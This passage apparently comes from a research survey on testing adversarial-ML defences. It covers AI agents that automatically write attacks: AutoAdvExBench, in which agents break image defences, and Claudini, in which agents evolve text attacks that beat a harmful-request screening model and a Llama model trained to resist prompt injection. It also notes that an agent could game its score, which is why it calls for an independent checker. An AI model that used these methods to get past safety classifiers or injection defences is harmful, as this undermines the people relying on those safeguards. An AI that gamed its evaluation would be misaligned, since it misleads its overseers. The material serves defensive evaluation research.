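The budget should also include failed attempts and additional attackers. Jain and colleagues found that three language models attacking separately discovered between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one did alone, but the three models together used three times the budget. Pooling their results therefore revealed weaknesses that a single attacker had missed. Showing that a variety of attackers is a better use of the budget would require giving the best attacker the same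 tripled budget.

### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy had worked against all thirteen defences. An AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it isn't limited to a single strategy, so it might be able to automate adaptive attacks if it can do the work of a specialist.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench*. They gave agents the code of 51 image defences from published research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to below half its normal level. Their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences but only 37% of the research defences. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the research defences. These results date from July 2025, so current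 agents could probably do much better.

The March 2025 preprint of *AutoAdvExBench*, an earlier version of the study, shows where agents failed. It split the task into four stages: getting the defence to run, making it differentiable, taking one useful gradient step, and extending this to PGD. The best agent completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research defences, so half of its 40 failures came because it could not get the defence to run. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version didn't have. These failures don't measure robustness. The agent also never found the right correction for masked gradients, and this is the skill that attacks on layered defences most often require.

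The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Carlini and colleagues set no limit on what an attacker may spend, but they encourage researchers to report failed attempts, running time and cost.

*Claudini* (2026) had agents write and improve general attack algorithms rather than attack one defence directly. These algorithms search for text that misleads a language model. The agents started from 33 existing methods, tested each new idea under a fixed computing budget, and could build on the results. The attacker had access to the target's weights and gradients.

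One target was an open-weight OpenAI model that screens text for harmful requests. On 40 requests not used during development, the best existing method succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 75% and 80% for the best methods from two separate runs. Another target was a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method, after automated tuning, succeeded against it 82% of the time, and the agents' attack succeeded 100% of the time. The agents had developed that attack on other models and an unrelated task, so it was not tailored to this defence.

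Developing the attacks took little computation. Each run against the screening model tried 100 ideas at about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations each, or 10¹⁷ in total, while a single attack in the final test could use 3 × 10¹⁷. These figures exclude the agents' own computation. But once an agent has written a better algorithm, anyone can reuse it, so a defence that relies on attacks being hard work to design loses that protection.

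Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. An agent that started with only one of the 33 methods did much worse, even with internet access. Agents may therefore be best at finding weaknesses that known techniques can exploit, and less reliable against a defence that takes a new idea to break. Tramèr and colleagues also used known techniques to break the thirteen defences they studied. In the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, people still did better than automated search.

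*Claudini* proposes that such an automated search should be the minimum test for any new defence. The low cost makes this reasonable, provided that evaluators check the agent's work. An agent rewarded for lowering accuracy could exploit an error like the one that let changes build up over 20 rounds, and *Claudini* allowed for human intervention in case an agent gamed its score. A separate program that the agent can't modify should therefore check every altered input against the threat model. The final score should come from inputs that the agent hasn't seen. On the screening model, one existing method fitted its single practice request almost perfectly but succeeded on only 30% of the new ones.
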